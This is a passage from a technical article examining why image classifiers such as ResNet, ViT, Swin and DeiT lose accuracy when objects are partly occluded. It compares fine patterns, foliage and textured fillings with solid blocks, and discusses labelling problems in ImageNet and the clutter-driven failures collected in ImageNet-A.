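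Snow and rain did more harm than the larger shapes in nearly every case. With about 80% of the image covered, PE-Core ViT-L/14 still named about 59% of the vehicles behind bars, a loss of 21.6 points, but only about 21% of those behind rain, a loss of 60.2 points. Van Woerden and colleagues state that continuous occluders did less harm in all their experiments, but in their own results ViT-B/16 retained slightly less accuracy behind bars than behind rain, and 5.5 points less than behind snow.

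The difference between patterns shrinks in larger models. The smallest PE-Core model scored 21.5 points higher for the slide than for snow, and the largest scored 7.2 points higher. The largest model also takes images twice as wide, so its size may not be the only reason.

Adapting a model to clear photographs of the vehicles made it lose a larger share of its accuracy to snow. A linear probe, which trains only a new final layer, raised another CLIP-type model's accuracy on clear images from 55.6% to 84.0%. Its score for snow, meaning the average share of that accuracy it kept, fell from 54.0% to 36.0%, while its score for the slide barely changed. With snow covering 30% of the image, the adapted model was less accurate than the original (43.1% compared with 49.1%). Training the whole network worked better, giving 93.3% accuracy on clear images and a score of 44.5% for snow. Multiplying the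 two figures gives an average accuracy of about 42% over all levels of snow, compared with 30% for the original.

These patterns are grey and laid over still photographs, whereas real snow is white, moves, and often blurs. The percentages refer to the whole image, not the vehicle. Van Woerden and colleagues ran each evaluation only once, on a few hundred images, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The gaps of 15 to 20 points between rain and larger shapes are harder to explain that way.

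A finer pattern can sometimes do less harm, however. In *Understanding the Robustness of Vision Models and Humans to Occlusion-Based Corruptions*, Lu (2023) varied the grain of artificial masks from large chunks to fine pepper noise. Accuracy was lowest at medium grain and higher at both extremes, for both pretrained models and people.

Averaging within a filter may explain this. On a one-pixel checkerboard, a 7-by-7 filter always covers 24 or 25 visible pixels, spread evenly over its area. Where the object varies smoothly, these pixels contribute about half as much as all 49 would, so the network receives something like a low-contrast copy of the picture. Larger occluders can hide a whole eye or wheel, which averaging cannot recover.

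Lu's result is compatible with Kassaw and colleagues', because they measured how far Swin fell behind people, while Lu measured the accuracy of each. But Lu's result means that diffuseness alone isn't enough to predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

### Mixed patches in a vision transformer

Kassaw and colleagues suggest that small occluders do harm by contaminating patches. If an occluder fills some patches completely and leaves others clean, attention can favour the clean ones. If it covers a few pixels in every patch, each patch's vector mixes the occluder with the object, and no choice of attention weights can separate them.

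Suppose an image 224 pixels square is divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A grey checkerboard of 16-pixel squares, aligned with the patches, covers 98 of them and leaves 98 clean. A checkerboard of 4-pixel squares also hides half of the image but leaves no patch clean. Each patch then has 128 grey pixels and 128 from the picture, so half of the 768 numbers that go into its vector come from the occluder.

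The next table gives the figures for all five square sizes when the board is lined up with the patches. Its last column is for 4-pixel patches, the usual size in Swin.

| Side of square | Diffuseness | Clean 16-pixel patches, out of 196 | Clean 4-pixel patches, out of 3,136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 pixels | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 pixels | 0.25 | 0 | 1,568 |
| 8 pixels | 0.125 | 0 | 1,568 |
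| 16 pixels | 0.0625 | 98 | 1,568 |

The clean patches depend on alignment. Shifting the 16-pixel board by 8 pixels both across and down leaves none of the 196 patches clean, because each 16-pixel patch then contains corners of four squares, two of them grey. The cover and diffuseness stay the same, and a person would hardly notice the change. This suggests a direct test. If contamination causes the errors, the shift should sharply reduce the accuracy of a model with 16-pixel patches and have little effect on people.

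The account also fits Swin's results imperfectly. If only the first layer's patches mattered, Swin should have done about as well with 4-pixel squares as with 16-pixel ones, because half of its patches stay clean in both cases. But the gap between Swin and people was large at 4 pixels and narrowed only at 8 and above. Swin merges neighbouring patches in later stages, so grey and picture mix at the first merger with a 4-pixel checkerboard and at the second with an 8-pixel one. This mixing might explain the result. Resizing an image after drawing the pattern would also misalign the squares with the patches, leaving fewer patches clean than the table suggests.

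Kassaw and colleagues looked for contamination in the attention weights of another model, ViT-B, because Swin's weights are harder to display. At 50% cover, ViT-B's weights on the visible parts of the object were high when the squares were large and fell as the squares shrank below the size of a patch.

This probably does not reflect an ability to disregard large occluders, because in the same benchmark ViT-B's accuracy fell from 80.0% on unoccluded objects to 41.1% when solid white boxes hid up to half of the object. The CNN ResNet-50 still scored 74.4% with the same boxes.

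The vehicle study included two CLIP models that differ only in patch size. ViT-B/16, which has the smaller patches, retained 9.8 points more of its accuracy than ViT-B/32 in snow, 8.8 points more in rain and 7 points more behind grid cells. The two were level on the slide. The gains in snow, rain and grid cells fit the patch account, since a smaller patch is more likely to miss the occluder. But ViT-B/16 did 6.1 points worse behind the bars, where the account predicts it should do better. At 50% cover, the gaps between the bars are about 19 pixels wide, which is wide enough for an unobstructed 16-pixel patch but not a 32-pixel one.

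Snow also shows that a contaminated patch is still useful. At 10% cover, the dots occupy about 26 of a patch's 256 pixels on average, and hardly any patch is free of them. ViT-B/16 still retained 60% of its accuracy on average over the whole range of cover, while guessing among the 18 classes would have retained only 16%. If contaminated patches were useless, accuracy would have collapsed at 10% cover. Contamination therefore seems to weaken the evidence in a patch gradually.

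Later work by Kassaw, the benchmark's first author, gives the patch account some indirect support. In *Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of Partial Object Occlusion* (2025), Kassaw placed extra components before a vision transformer to filter out diffuse occlusion, and the transformer's accuracy on such images rose. Filtering would probably help whatever the cause of the errors, so the result can't show that patches are the cause.

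### Thin occluders in a CNN

A CNN has no patches of this kind, but it is at least as sensitive to fine patterns. In the vehicle study, CLIP's ResNet-50x4, a CNN, and its ViT-B/16 were equally accurate on clear images. Their robustness scores differed by 2.6 points for the slide, but the ResNet scored 21.8 points lower than the ViT in snow and 22.1 points lower in rain.

One cause is the width of the filters. A filter's output changes if any pixel under it belongs to the occluder, so an occluder affects more outputs than it has pixels. *Increasing CNN Robustness to Occlusions by Reducing Filter Support* (Osherov and Lindenbaum, 2017) illustrates this with a 3-by-3-pixel image in which one pixel is covered. A 2-by-2 filter, applied at every position where it overlaps the image, gives 16 outputs, and the covered pixel affects 4 of them (25%). A 3-by-3 filter gives 25 outputs, and the covered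 pixel affects 9 of them (36%).

Thin occluders affect many more of a network's filter outputs than a solid object that covers the same area. The filters in ResNet's first layer are 7 pixels wide. If vertical wires 2 pixels wide repeat every 8 pixels across a 224-pixel image, they cover 25% of it and leave gaps of 6 pixels. The filter is wider than the gaps, so it touches a wire at every position. A solid bar that covers the same 25% is 56 pixels wide and affects only the outputs of filters centered on the bar or within 3 pixels of it, a strip of 62 pixels or 28% of the width.

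Osherov and Lindenbaum found that training can reduce this sensitivity a little. They compared a VGG16 network trained on ordinary images with one also trained on occluded images. In the five layers they report, 56% to 76% of the filters were more spread out in the network trained without occlusion. The differences were very small, as they point out, and a network trained on occluded images might be more robust for other reasons. They therefore trained networks on unoccluded images with a penalty for spread-out filters. These networks also became more robust to occlusion, which is better evidence that the spread of the filters matters.

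The change in an affected output depends on the contrast between the occluder and what it hides. Early filters respond strongly to edges, and a wire adds two long edges that don't belong to the object. The diffuseness measure is closely related to the number of these false edges, because the length of the occluder's border is 4 times its diffuseness times the number of pixels it covers. A single box that hides half of a 224-pixel image has a border of about 630 pixels, while a checkerboard of 4-pixel squares that hides the same area has nearly 25,000 pixels of border inside the image.

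If false edges matter, recolouring a line to blend in should reduce the harm, even though it still hides the same pixels. In *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition models*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) drew horizontal lines over 80 objects, covering about a quarter of each. Some lines were black, and others matched the colour of the object or the background. CNNs such as ResNet were significantly more accurate with the matching lines than with the black ones, so part of the loss in accuracy came from what the black lines added to the image.

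This is good evidence that contrast matters, but edges are only one possible reason. Black pixels also shift the weighted sums inside the filters, and lines in the object's own colour preserve some of its colour information. Testing black lines with blurred borders would help separate these effects.

King and colleagues found that vision transformers were far more robust than the standard CNNs, and that the colour of the lines made little difference to them. The same was true of ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN that borrows several features from transformers, so convolution alone can't explain the problem. ConvNeXt differs from ResNet in its layers and usually in its training too, and the comparison doesn't show which of these changes helped.

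Van Woerden and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage in their own tests to attention, which covers the whole image from the first layer. A CNN combines distant regions only in later layers, after the occluder has already affected its local features. The ConvNeXt results suggest that this is at most part of the explanation, since ConvNeXt also builds its representation of the image from local filters.

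Thin occluders also cut the object's real outline into short pieces. A mesh might break the smooth curve of a bird's back into a dozen separate dashes. Features in deeper layers that respond to the whole curve then receive weaker input, unless the network has learned to join the dashes.

In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) tested 50 people and more than 1,000 models on objects broken into fragments. People remained accurate even with few contours present, while most models scored barely above chance. Only models trained on about 5 billion examples began to approach human performance.

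People in that study recognised objects better from fragments with a direction, such as short dashes, than from fragments without one. Some models had the same preference, and those models were more accurate. The preference grew with the size of the training set. These findings suggest that joining contours is a learned skill which most models, whether CNNs or not, acquire only weakly. The test is weaker evidence of how well models recognise objects behind a mesh, where they must join the object's broken outline and also exclude the mesh's edges.

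### Tests with foliage

Foliage is harder to study than a checkerboard because leaves vary in size, cast shadows and often resemble the background. Pegoraro and Pflugfelder's 2020 paper, part of research on border surveillance, used three videos of people behind trees in a forest. Annotators drew 33,933 boxes around people in the 18,360 frames and sorted the boxes into four levels of occlusion, from none to heavy.

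In tests, three detectors of the time, Faster R-CNN, YOLO and Mask R-CNN, were all unreliable once the foliage was moderately dense. The results are curves without a summary number, so it isn't possible to say how much foliage reduced accuracy compared with a solid trunk.

They attribute the difference to the size of the visible parts. Earlier research had found that people can recognise an object from a surprisingly small fragment of an image, but that recognition fails below a minimum size. A parked car that hides a person's legs keeps the head and shoulders in view, and a detector can recognise the person from those. Foliage may expose just as much of the person in total, but in pieces that are each too small to recognise.

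A solid occluder over one half of a 224-pixel image leaves a clear area 112 pixels wide, while a checkerboard of 4-pixel squares hides the same total area but leaves clear squares only 4 pixels wide.

This argument applies to both CNNs and vision transformers, and it holds even if the occluder adds nothing misleading. If it is right, a wide-meshed fence should do little harm, because its gaps are large enough to show whole parts. The forest videos don't test the argument directly, because people deeper in the forest are likely to be smaller in the image, darker and lower in contrast as well as more fragmented.

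Some of the apparent errors in such a test come from the scoring. In one frame, a detector found a person but drew its box around only the visible part, so the intersection over union was about 0.2, well below the usual threshold of 0.5. In others, it detected a person's head and body as two people. Pegoraro and Pflugfelder therefore cut out the region around each labelled person and counted a success if the detector found anyone there. They measured false alarms on 45,340 regions without people.

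The detectors still did poorly on moderate and heavy foliage under this more lenient rule, so badly drawn boxes can't account for the failures. However, the labels were uncertain, because under heavy occlusion annotators could often tell roughly where a person was but not where the body ended.

A newer model also failed to recognize an object behind simulated leaves. In *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026) covered a greyscale cartoon of an ape with randomly placed grey triangles and had CLIP's ViT-B/32 choose among 24 labels, as a baseline for a method that recovers objects from video. On single images, classification failed once the triangles hid more than about 30% of the ape. At about 90% cover, accuracy was 2.0%, slightly below the 4.2% expected from guessing.

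Pflugfelder and colleagues argue that even algorithms built for partial occlusion would not work well in such conditions, because they need large visible regions. Their test is consistent with this, but it used a single drawing and had no solid occluders for comparison. The background was the same grey as the triangles, so the ape's outline merged with its surroundings wherever a triangle crossed it. The 30% limit therefore applies to that drawing and model, and the limit for a photograph of a real animal behind leaves could be quite different.

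## Does an occluder only hide evidence, or does it also mislead?

An occluder hides evidence for the right label, and its own colours and textures can also add evidence for a wrong one. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a cat in front of a vehicle. Units that respond to fur become active and distort the network's response to the vehicle, whereas a plain patch over the same area would activate fewer misleading units. A better model could disregard the fur, though it still couldn't recover evidence that isn't in the image.

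### A toy classifier with 49 cells

A simplified version of ResNet's scoring formula shows how hiding evidence differs from misleading the classifier. The classifier divides the image into 49 cells, gives each cell a value for every label, and averages the values for each label. Suppose a bird fills 20 cells, each with a value of 3 for "bird", and the background cells have a value of 0 for every label. The score for "bird" is then 20 × 3 ÷ 49 ≈ 1.22.

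A fence in front of the bird now covers 10 of the bird's cells and 14 cells of background. Each of these 24 cells adds 2.5 to the score for "fence" and nothing to the score for "bird".

| | Score for "bird" | Score for "fence" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in front | 1.22 | 0 | bird |
| Fence over 10 bird cells and 14 others | 0.61 | 1.22 | fence |
| Grey, worth nothing, over the same 24 cells | 0.61 | 0 | bird |
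| Fence over the 10 bird cells only | 0.61 | 0.51 | bird |

Covering half of the bird halves its score, whatever the cover looks like, but the answer changes only when the cover also adds evidence for another object. In the last row, the fence hides just as much of the bird but still scores lower than the bird, so the change in the answer comes from the 14 fence cells that hide nothing.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a real classifier that works much like this. They changed ResNet-50 so that it scores small image patches separately, then averages the scores. With patches 33 pixels wide, the correct label was among the network's top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet images. It mislabeled a photograph of a cleaver as "Granny Smith" because the picture also contained green cucumber with edges like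 an apple's. VGG-16 also misclassified this photograph.

The toy leaves out interactions that occur in most networks. Each cell's value also depends on its surroundings, so a fence can change the values of bird cells it doesn't cover. Parts can also be worth more together than separately, as an eye and a beak might be. Brendel and Bethge tested for this by masking patches one at a time and then all at once. If evidence adds up, the separate changes in the score should sum to the change from masking all the patches. They nearly did in VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less so in deeper and more accurate networks.

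A vision transformer with a class token doesn't take a plain average either. Attention can give the fence more or less weight than its area would suggest. The fence could also raise the score for "bird" if many training photographs showed birds on fences, or lower it if fences usually appeared with other things.

### Changing the filling but not the mask

An experiment can separate the effect of hiding evidence from that of misleading the system by keeping the covered area fixed and changing only what fills it. The drop in accuracy from a clear image to one with a neutral filling measures the lost evidence, and any further drop with a textured filling measures how much the texture misleads. King and colleagues ran a test of this kind by drawing black and coloured lines over objects, and found that hidden pixels can't account for the whole loss of accuracy in older CNNs.

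It is hard to cover part of an image with something neutral. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. As the black area grew, the predictions shifted towards a few labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", that reasonably describe a pattern of black squares but not the photographs underneath. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions were unrelated to the original ones.

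Lost evidence is unlikely to be the main reason ResNet-50 changed its answers, because it changed them quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first.

Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because one can leave patches out of the input instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, its prediction usually stayed the same even with large parts of the image missing. When the prediction did change, the new one tended to be related to the original. For one photograph of a flatworm, the transformer's new prediction was "sea slug", while ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were blacked out.

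That comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. But Jain and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out at random, and the retrained network changed its answers much less often. The black patches hid the same evidence from both versions, so the original network's response to the patches themselves caused much of its difficulty. Some of the improvement may also come from practice at recognising objects from fragments.

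Experiments that use black or grey as the neutral filling probably overestimate the harm from lost evidence and underestimate the harm from misleading evidence. Even the plain circular masks in the test by Tousi and colleagues biased many networks towards "clock" and "bottle".

### Boxes filled with black, noise or stripes

Kassaw and colleagues tested several fillings on a large scale. They took the unoccluded images in their benchmark and pasted on boxes of white, black, random coloured noise or zebra print, or objects cut out of other photographs. They placed and sized all the boxes by the same random procedure, so the average cover should be similar for every filling, although each image got a new box each time. The next table gives top-1 accuracy when more than half of the object was hidden, with real occluders for comparison. DeiT is a vision transformer with the same basic design as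 ViT-B but a different training recipe, and ResNeXt is a later variant of ResNet.

| | Nothing hidden | White | Black | Noise | Zebra print | Pasted objects | Real occluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin with Mixup | 89.4% | 75.8% | 78.9% | 79.3% | 75.4% | 73.1% | 59.7% |
| Swin | 89.1% | 72.2% | 78.5% | 77.1% | 76.2% | 69.8% | 59.4% |
| DeiT | 86.2% | 72.8% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 35.9% | 73.1% | 57.4% |
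| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1% | 54.7% | 57.4% | 51.4% | 26.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 50.3% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 46.8% |
| ViT-B | 80.0% | 31.7% | 25.8% | 36.6% | 15.6% | 35.4% | 47.7% |

DeiT lost 11.4 points when black boxes hid most of the object, and another 38.9 points when the boxes were striped. Swin lost 10.6 points with black boxes and only 2.3 more with striped ones. The artificial test set has about 24,500 images across the five types of occluder, so chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

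The results for lighter cover are even clearer. When black boxes hid up to half of the object, DeiT was 86.2% accurate, the same as with nothing hidden. Behind striped boxes at the same level of cover, it was 70.8% accurate. Hiding that much of the object had no measurable effect by itself, so the stripes account for the drop of about 15 points.

The stripes may be unusually misleading because "zebra" is one of the benchmark's 23 labels, so a striped box could add evidence for "zebra" just as the toy fence adds evidence for "fence". Contrast alone is a poor explanation, since boxes of noise also have strong contrast and DeiT recognized objects more accurately behind those than behind black boxes. Kassaw and colleagues don't report which wrong labels the models chose, but counting the "zebra" answers would show whether the zebra explanation is right.

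It's also unclear why Swin resisted the stripes. Attention alone doesn't provide the protection, since DeiT is a transformer too. Training sometimes helps. ResNeXt-50 scored 48.4% behind stripes when trained with CutMix and 26.7% without it, while its score behind black boxes hardly changed (55.6% and 57.4%). CutMix seems to have made this network harder to mislead but no better at coping with lost evidence. It didn't protect DeiT in the same way, which scored 35.7% behind stripes with CutMix.

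ViT-B came last of the 14 models on every type of artificial occluder, yet it recognized objects more accurately behind real occluders than behind any artificial type. The other 13 models were all more accurate with black boxes than with real occluders. The transformer design can't be the cause, because DeiT shares it and did well. A problem with how ViT-B was trained or tested could explain the results, though Kassaw and colleagues do not identify one. Until someone repeats the test, ViT-B's scores are weak evidence about transformers in general.

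### Why real occluders look harder than artificial ones

For the best models, real occluders were harder than most artificial ones. Swin with Mixup scored 59.7% on objects behind real occluders and between 73.1% and 79.3% on objects behind artificial ones. This may be because real occluders are more misleading than boxes, but the images also differ in other ways.

An animal partly hidden in a crowd often stands further from the camera than the one in front, so it's likely to be smaller and less sharp in the image. The artificial occluders, by contrast, were all added to objects that had been in clear view.

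Swin with Mixup retained 82% to 89% of its accuracy when the artificial occluders covered part of the object. With real occluders, it retained 67% on the full test set but 82% on the set that people labelled, which had no small or blurred images. Size and blur could therefore account for most of the difference between real and artificial occlusion. This estimate is rough because it depends on 184 images per level.

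Familiarity with the occluder's shape may also matter. Many recent models train with CutMix, which pastes rectangular pieces of one image onto another, so a rectangular box over an object may cause fewer errors than a branch.

Kassaw and colleagues did not claim that artificial occluders reproduce the size of the loss. They asked whether artificial occluders put models in the same order as real ones, and used a standard rank test, the Friedman test, to find out. The test treats the six types of occluder (one real, five artificial) as judges who each rank the 14 models from best to worst. It then averages each model's six ranks and measures how far these averages spread out:

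Q = 12n ÷ (k(k + 1)) × sum over all models of (average rank − (k + 1) ÷ 2)²

Here k is the number of models, 14, and n is the number of judges, 6. If the judges ranked at random, every model's average rank would be close to 7.5 and Q would be about 13. If all six judges gave the same ranking, Q would be 78. Q was 71.0 when up to half of the object was hidden and 65.5 when more than half was. Random rankings would produce values this high less than once in 100 million tries.

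The rankings therefore agree closely, but they do not show how much accuracy a model loses. DeiT, for example, fell only from sixth with black boxes as occluders to eighth with striped ones, even though its accuracy more than halved.

Rejecting random rankings is also weak evidence that artificial occluders can stand in for real ones, because five of the six rankings come from artificial occluders. If those five were identical and the ranking from real occluders were their exact reverse, Q would still be about 35, well above the threshold of about 22 for rejecting random rankings. The actual ranking from real occluders is much closer to the others, and Swin with Mixup is at or near the top of all six. An artificial test is probably good enough for choosing between Swin and an old CNN, but it can't predict how many errors either will make when a hedge blocks part of a camera's view.

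### Foliage, rubble and smoke in the same mask

In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) compared natural textures while keeping the mask the same. They took photographs of cars from 196 categories, generated smooth, irregular masks covering up to 90% of the image, and filled the masks with plain grey or with foliage, smoke or rubble cut out of real photographs. The classifier was DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images, which they then trained on unoccluded cars.

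All three natural textures reduced accuracy more than grey did, and vegetation and rubble reduced it more than smoke did. Gijzen and colleagues plot accuracy against the amount of cover but do not give a number for each texture, so the size of the difference is hard to state. But the order fits the idea that occluders also mislead, since leaves and broken stone have much more texture than smoke.

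None of the 196 labels is "vegetation" or "rubble", so the model can't have made these errors by naming the occluder. A small change to the toy classifier shows how leaves could still change the answer. Suppose each of the 10 visible cells of a car adds 3.0 to the score for the correct label and 2.8 to the score for a similar car. The correct label leads by 30 to 28 before averaging. If each of 24 cells of leaves happens to add 0.1 to the similar car's score and nothing to the correct label's, the similar car wins by 30.4 to 30. Closely related categories are especially easy to confuse this way because the margins between them are small.

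Gijzen and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image most influenced the network. These were mainly the visible parts of the car when the occluder was grey, but they often shifted onto the occluder when it was vegetation or rubble. The maps are examples rather than measurements, but they suggest that texture also makes the network give less weight to the parts of the car that are still visible.

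OASIC, the method the paper is named after, detects the occluder, paints it grey and picks a classifier trained for that amount of cover. Averaged over all levels of cover, its accuracy was 23.7 points higher than that of the classifier trained on unoccluded cars. Painting the occluder grey doesn't reveal any more of the car, so any gain from this step must have come from removing the occluder's texture. However, the 23.7 points also include the benefit of the extra training, so they don't measure how much the textures misled the network.

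### When "window screen" is a correct answer

ImageNet's 1,000 labels include "window screen" and "chainlink fence". If a model classifies a photograph of a bird behind a screen as "window screen", that label correctly describes an object in the photograph. The usual scoring still counts it as an error if the photograph is labeled as a bird.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that labelling every object in more than a million photographs was too expensive, so each photograph got one label. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contained an apple, a program could correctly name the apple and still be marked wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five answers per photograph and counted the result as correct if any of them matched the label.

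Allowing a system five answers proved too generous. On photographs with several objects, *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that systems scored much higher under this rule than when they were allowed one answer and any object in the picture was accepted. The extra answers evidently excused real mistakes as well as ambiguous labels.

Photographs with more than one valid label are common. An expert review of 20,000 validation images, described in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), found that roughly 20% had more than one. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images and found that 33.3% did. Their seven trained annotators marked every object that stood out at first sight, but they saw suggestions from several models, which may have influenced them. They also judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong,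 including those on the 3.8% of images that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) found that missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's apparent errors. In one example, a photograph labelled "ox" also shows a barn and a fence. The figure covers all kinds of additional objects, only some of which are occluders.

However, accepting all the valid labels doesn't always raise a model's score by much. With the new labels from Volkov and colleagues, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a multimodal model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, but the accuracy of EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 91.3%. Under the new labels, more correct answers count, but answers that matched an incorrect original label no longer do. A model trained on ImageNet has probably learned some of the dataset's labelling patterns,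 so it gains on some photographs and loses on others.

Whether "window screen" is an error depends on what the user wants the model to name.

| Answer for a bird behind a screen | Anything in the picture | The main object | The object in a marked box around the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bird" | correct | correct | correct |
| "Window screen" | correct | depends on the picture | error |
| "Crossword puzzle" | error | error | error |

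The middle column requires a judgement. Volkov and colleagues mark an object as dominant if a person notices it immediately, whatever its size. A picture can have several dominant objects or none. A fine screen that fills the whole frame might not count as dominant, because people look through it, whereas a chain-link fence close to the lens might.

If any valid label counts as correct, a model that always named the fence would score 100% on photographs of birds behind fences without recognising a single bird. Volkov and colleagues cropped images to each labelled object and tested the crops separately. They found that in about 10% of images, models misnamed the largest object but correctly named a smaller one. A score that requires only one correct label per image would hide those errors.

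Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by marking the target, as Kassaw and colleagues did for their human observers with a cross at the centre of the image. They can also remove the occluder's label from the list and check which remaining label scores highest. In the toy example, removing "fence" leaves "bird" with the highest score, 0.61, which shows that the visible half of the bird was enough to identify it. If "squirrel" had scored highest instead, the model would have misclassified the bird as well.

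## How can a model misread an object in full view?

In the toy classifier with 49 cells, an unobstructed bird scores 1.22. If clutter fills the other 29 cells and each adds 2.5 to the total for the clutter's label, that label scores 29 × 2.5 ÷ 49 ≈ 1.48. This is higher than the bird's score, so the classifier gives the wrong answer even though the whole bird is in view.

Even clutter that has no label of its own can cause this error, by raising the score of the label for an object it often appeared with in the training photographs.

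### Surroundings as evidence for a label

An ImageNet label applies to a whole photograph, and standard training does not specify which pixels it refers to. Training increases the weight of any feature that helps predict the label. If most training photographs that contain a nectar feeder are labeled "hummingbird", features that respond to feeders will gain a positive weight for "hummingbird".

Using surrounding objects as evidence works well on photographs that resemble the training set. Suppose feeders are ten times as common in photographs of hummingbirds as in photographs of sparrows, and a bird near a feeder has an appearance that is five times as likely for a sparrow as for a hummingbird. If the two labels are equally common and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds are 10 to 5, or 2 to 1, in favour of "hummingbird". A model that answers "hummingbird" will be right about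 two-thirds of the time on such photographs. In a garden where sparrows visit the feeder every day, the same model will mislabel sparrows that are in full view.

People learn such associations too. In *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022) replaced household objects in simulated homes with unfamiliar ones, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. After 40 short training clips, participants had to identify an object behind a black patch from its surroundings alone. Even those who had seen no labels during training did better than chance, though participants made many mistakes. Several models that learn from images without labels scored higher than the participants. Using surroundings is therefore not a fault in itself. Because the patch hid the object completely, the task can't show how people or models respond when a clearly visible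 object and its surroundings suggest different labels.

### ImageNet-A

Conflicts of this kind are common in ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues chose them because a neural network had misclassified them (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They used 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and avoided closely related ones, so that any mistake would be serious, such as calling a Persian cat a candle.

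For "Natural Adversarial Examples", researchers downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users had tagged the objects, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded a photograph if the networks named any crop correctly or if either gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion between classes at most 15 times. They then selected by hand clear pictures that showed only one of the classes. For dragonflies, the first filter cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the final selection kept 80.

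DenseNet-121, a CNN that was not used to filter the images in ImageNet-A, was about 2% accurate on them. Ordinary classifiers are usually at least 90% accurate on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the graduate students who worked on the dataset could name about 90% of the ImageNet-A images correctly.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" describes several kinds of failure found among tens of thousands of candidate photographs. Networks associated leaf-covered branches with the white-headed capuchin, a monkey, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They also associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. In a network with the first association, leaves in front of a bird hide parts of it and also add evidence for a monkey.

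Other failures had little to do with surroundings. Some networks relied heavily on colour, and one confidently labelled a photograph "banana" but labelled it correctly after its colour was changed. Thin lines radiating from a point could lead a network to answer "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders. Different images of a swimming alligator produced the labels "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". These examples come without counts, so they can't show which kind of failure is most common.

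DenseNet-121's 2% score greatly overstates how often networks fail on ordinary photographs, because the set contains only photographs that ResNet-50 had already mislabeled. Suppose networks A and B each mislabel 100 of the same 1,000 photographs, including 60 that both mislabel. Both networks are 90% accurate, but if a researcher keeps only the 100 photographs that A mislabeled, A scores 0% and B scores 40%. B's score depends on how much its errors overlap with A's. DenseNet-121's score is therefore strong evidence that CNNs of that period failed on the same photographs, but weak evidence of how often they failed.

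Hand selection widened the gap further because it kept pictures that people found clear. The final set contains 80 dragonfly pictures, about one in a thousand of those downloaded.

Later networks did much better. DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, scored 28.2%. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, cite a score of 83.7% for EfficientNet-L2, a very large CNN from 2020 trained on a vast number of additional images. They warn that extra images from the internet may have a similar origin to those in ImageNet-A, which could inflate such scores. Even so, the low scores of 2019 are now mainly a record of how the CNNs of the time failed.

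### Two tests of the clutter explanation

Li and colleagues suspected that surroundings were an important cause of these failures. Compared with ordinary ImageNet photographs, those in ImageNet-A had more clutter, smaller objects and stranger settings, such as stingrays on a shore instead of in water. The researchers mapped which parts of 100 of these photographs had most influenced a CNN's answer. In about 70% of the errors, the areas that supported the wrong label didn't overlap the object.

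If an object's surroundings cause the errors, a system that first locates the object should make fewer. Li and colleagues therefore trained a two-stage detector on ImageNet photographs with labelled boxes. In their best system, the detector proposed 20 regions in each photograph, EfficientNet-B7, a strong CNN classifier, labelled each one, and the most confident label became the answer. On ImageNet-A, this system scored 53.95% and the same classifier scored 44.70% on whole photographs, so localisation added only about 9 points.

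Li and colleagues also had ten volunteers crop the photographs by hand, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.17%. But cropping also enlarges the object, because the network scales every image to the same size. When the researchers adjusted the input size to keep the objects at roughly their original scale, accuracy was 16.94%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from removing the surroundings and the rest from enlarging the object.

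Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, got a much smaller gain from a similar test. When they used software to remove the background around each object, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 2.8%.

| Change to the ImageNet-A photographs | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector proposes regions | EfficientNet-B7 | 44.70% | 53.95% |
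| Cropped by hand, object enlarged | ResNet-50 | 0% | 25.17% |
| Cropped by hand, object at about its original size | ResNet-50 | 0% | 16.94% |
| Background removed by software | ResNet-50 | 0% | 2.8% |

ResNet-50 starts from 0% because the photographs were filtered to keep only those it misclassified. Almost any change to the image or the network would raise that score a little. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, it scored 2.17% on the unaltered photographs. The 2.8-point gain with the background removed is hardly larger, so by itself it's almost no evidence that the removal helped. The 16.94% from hand cropping is far too large to explain this way.

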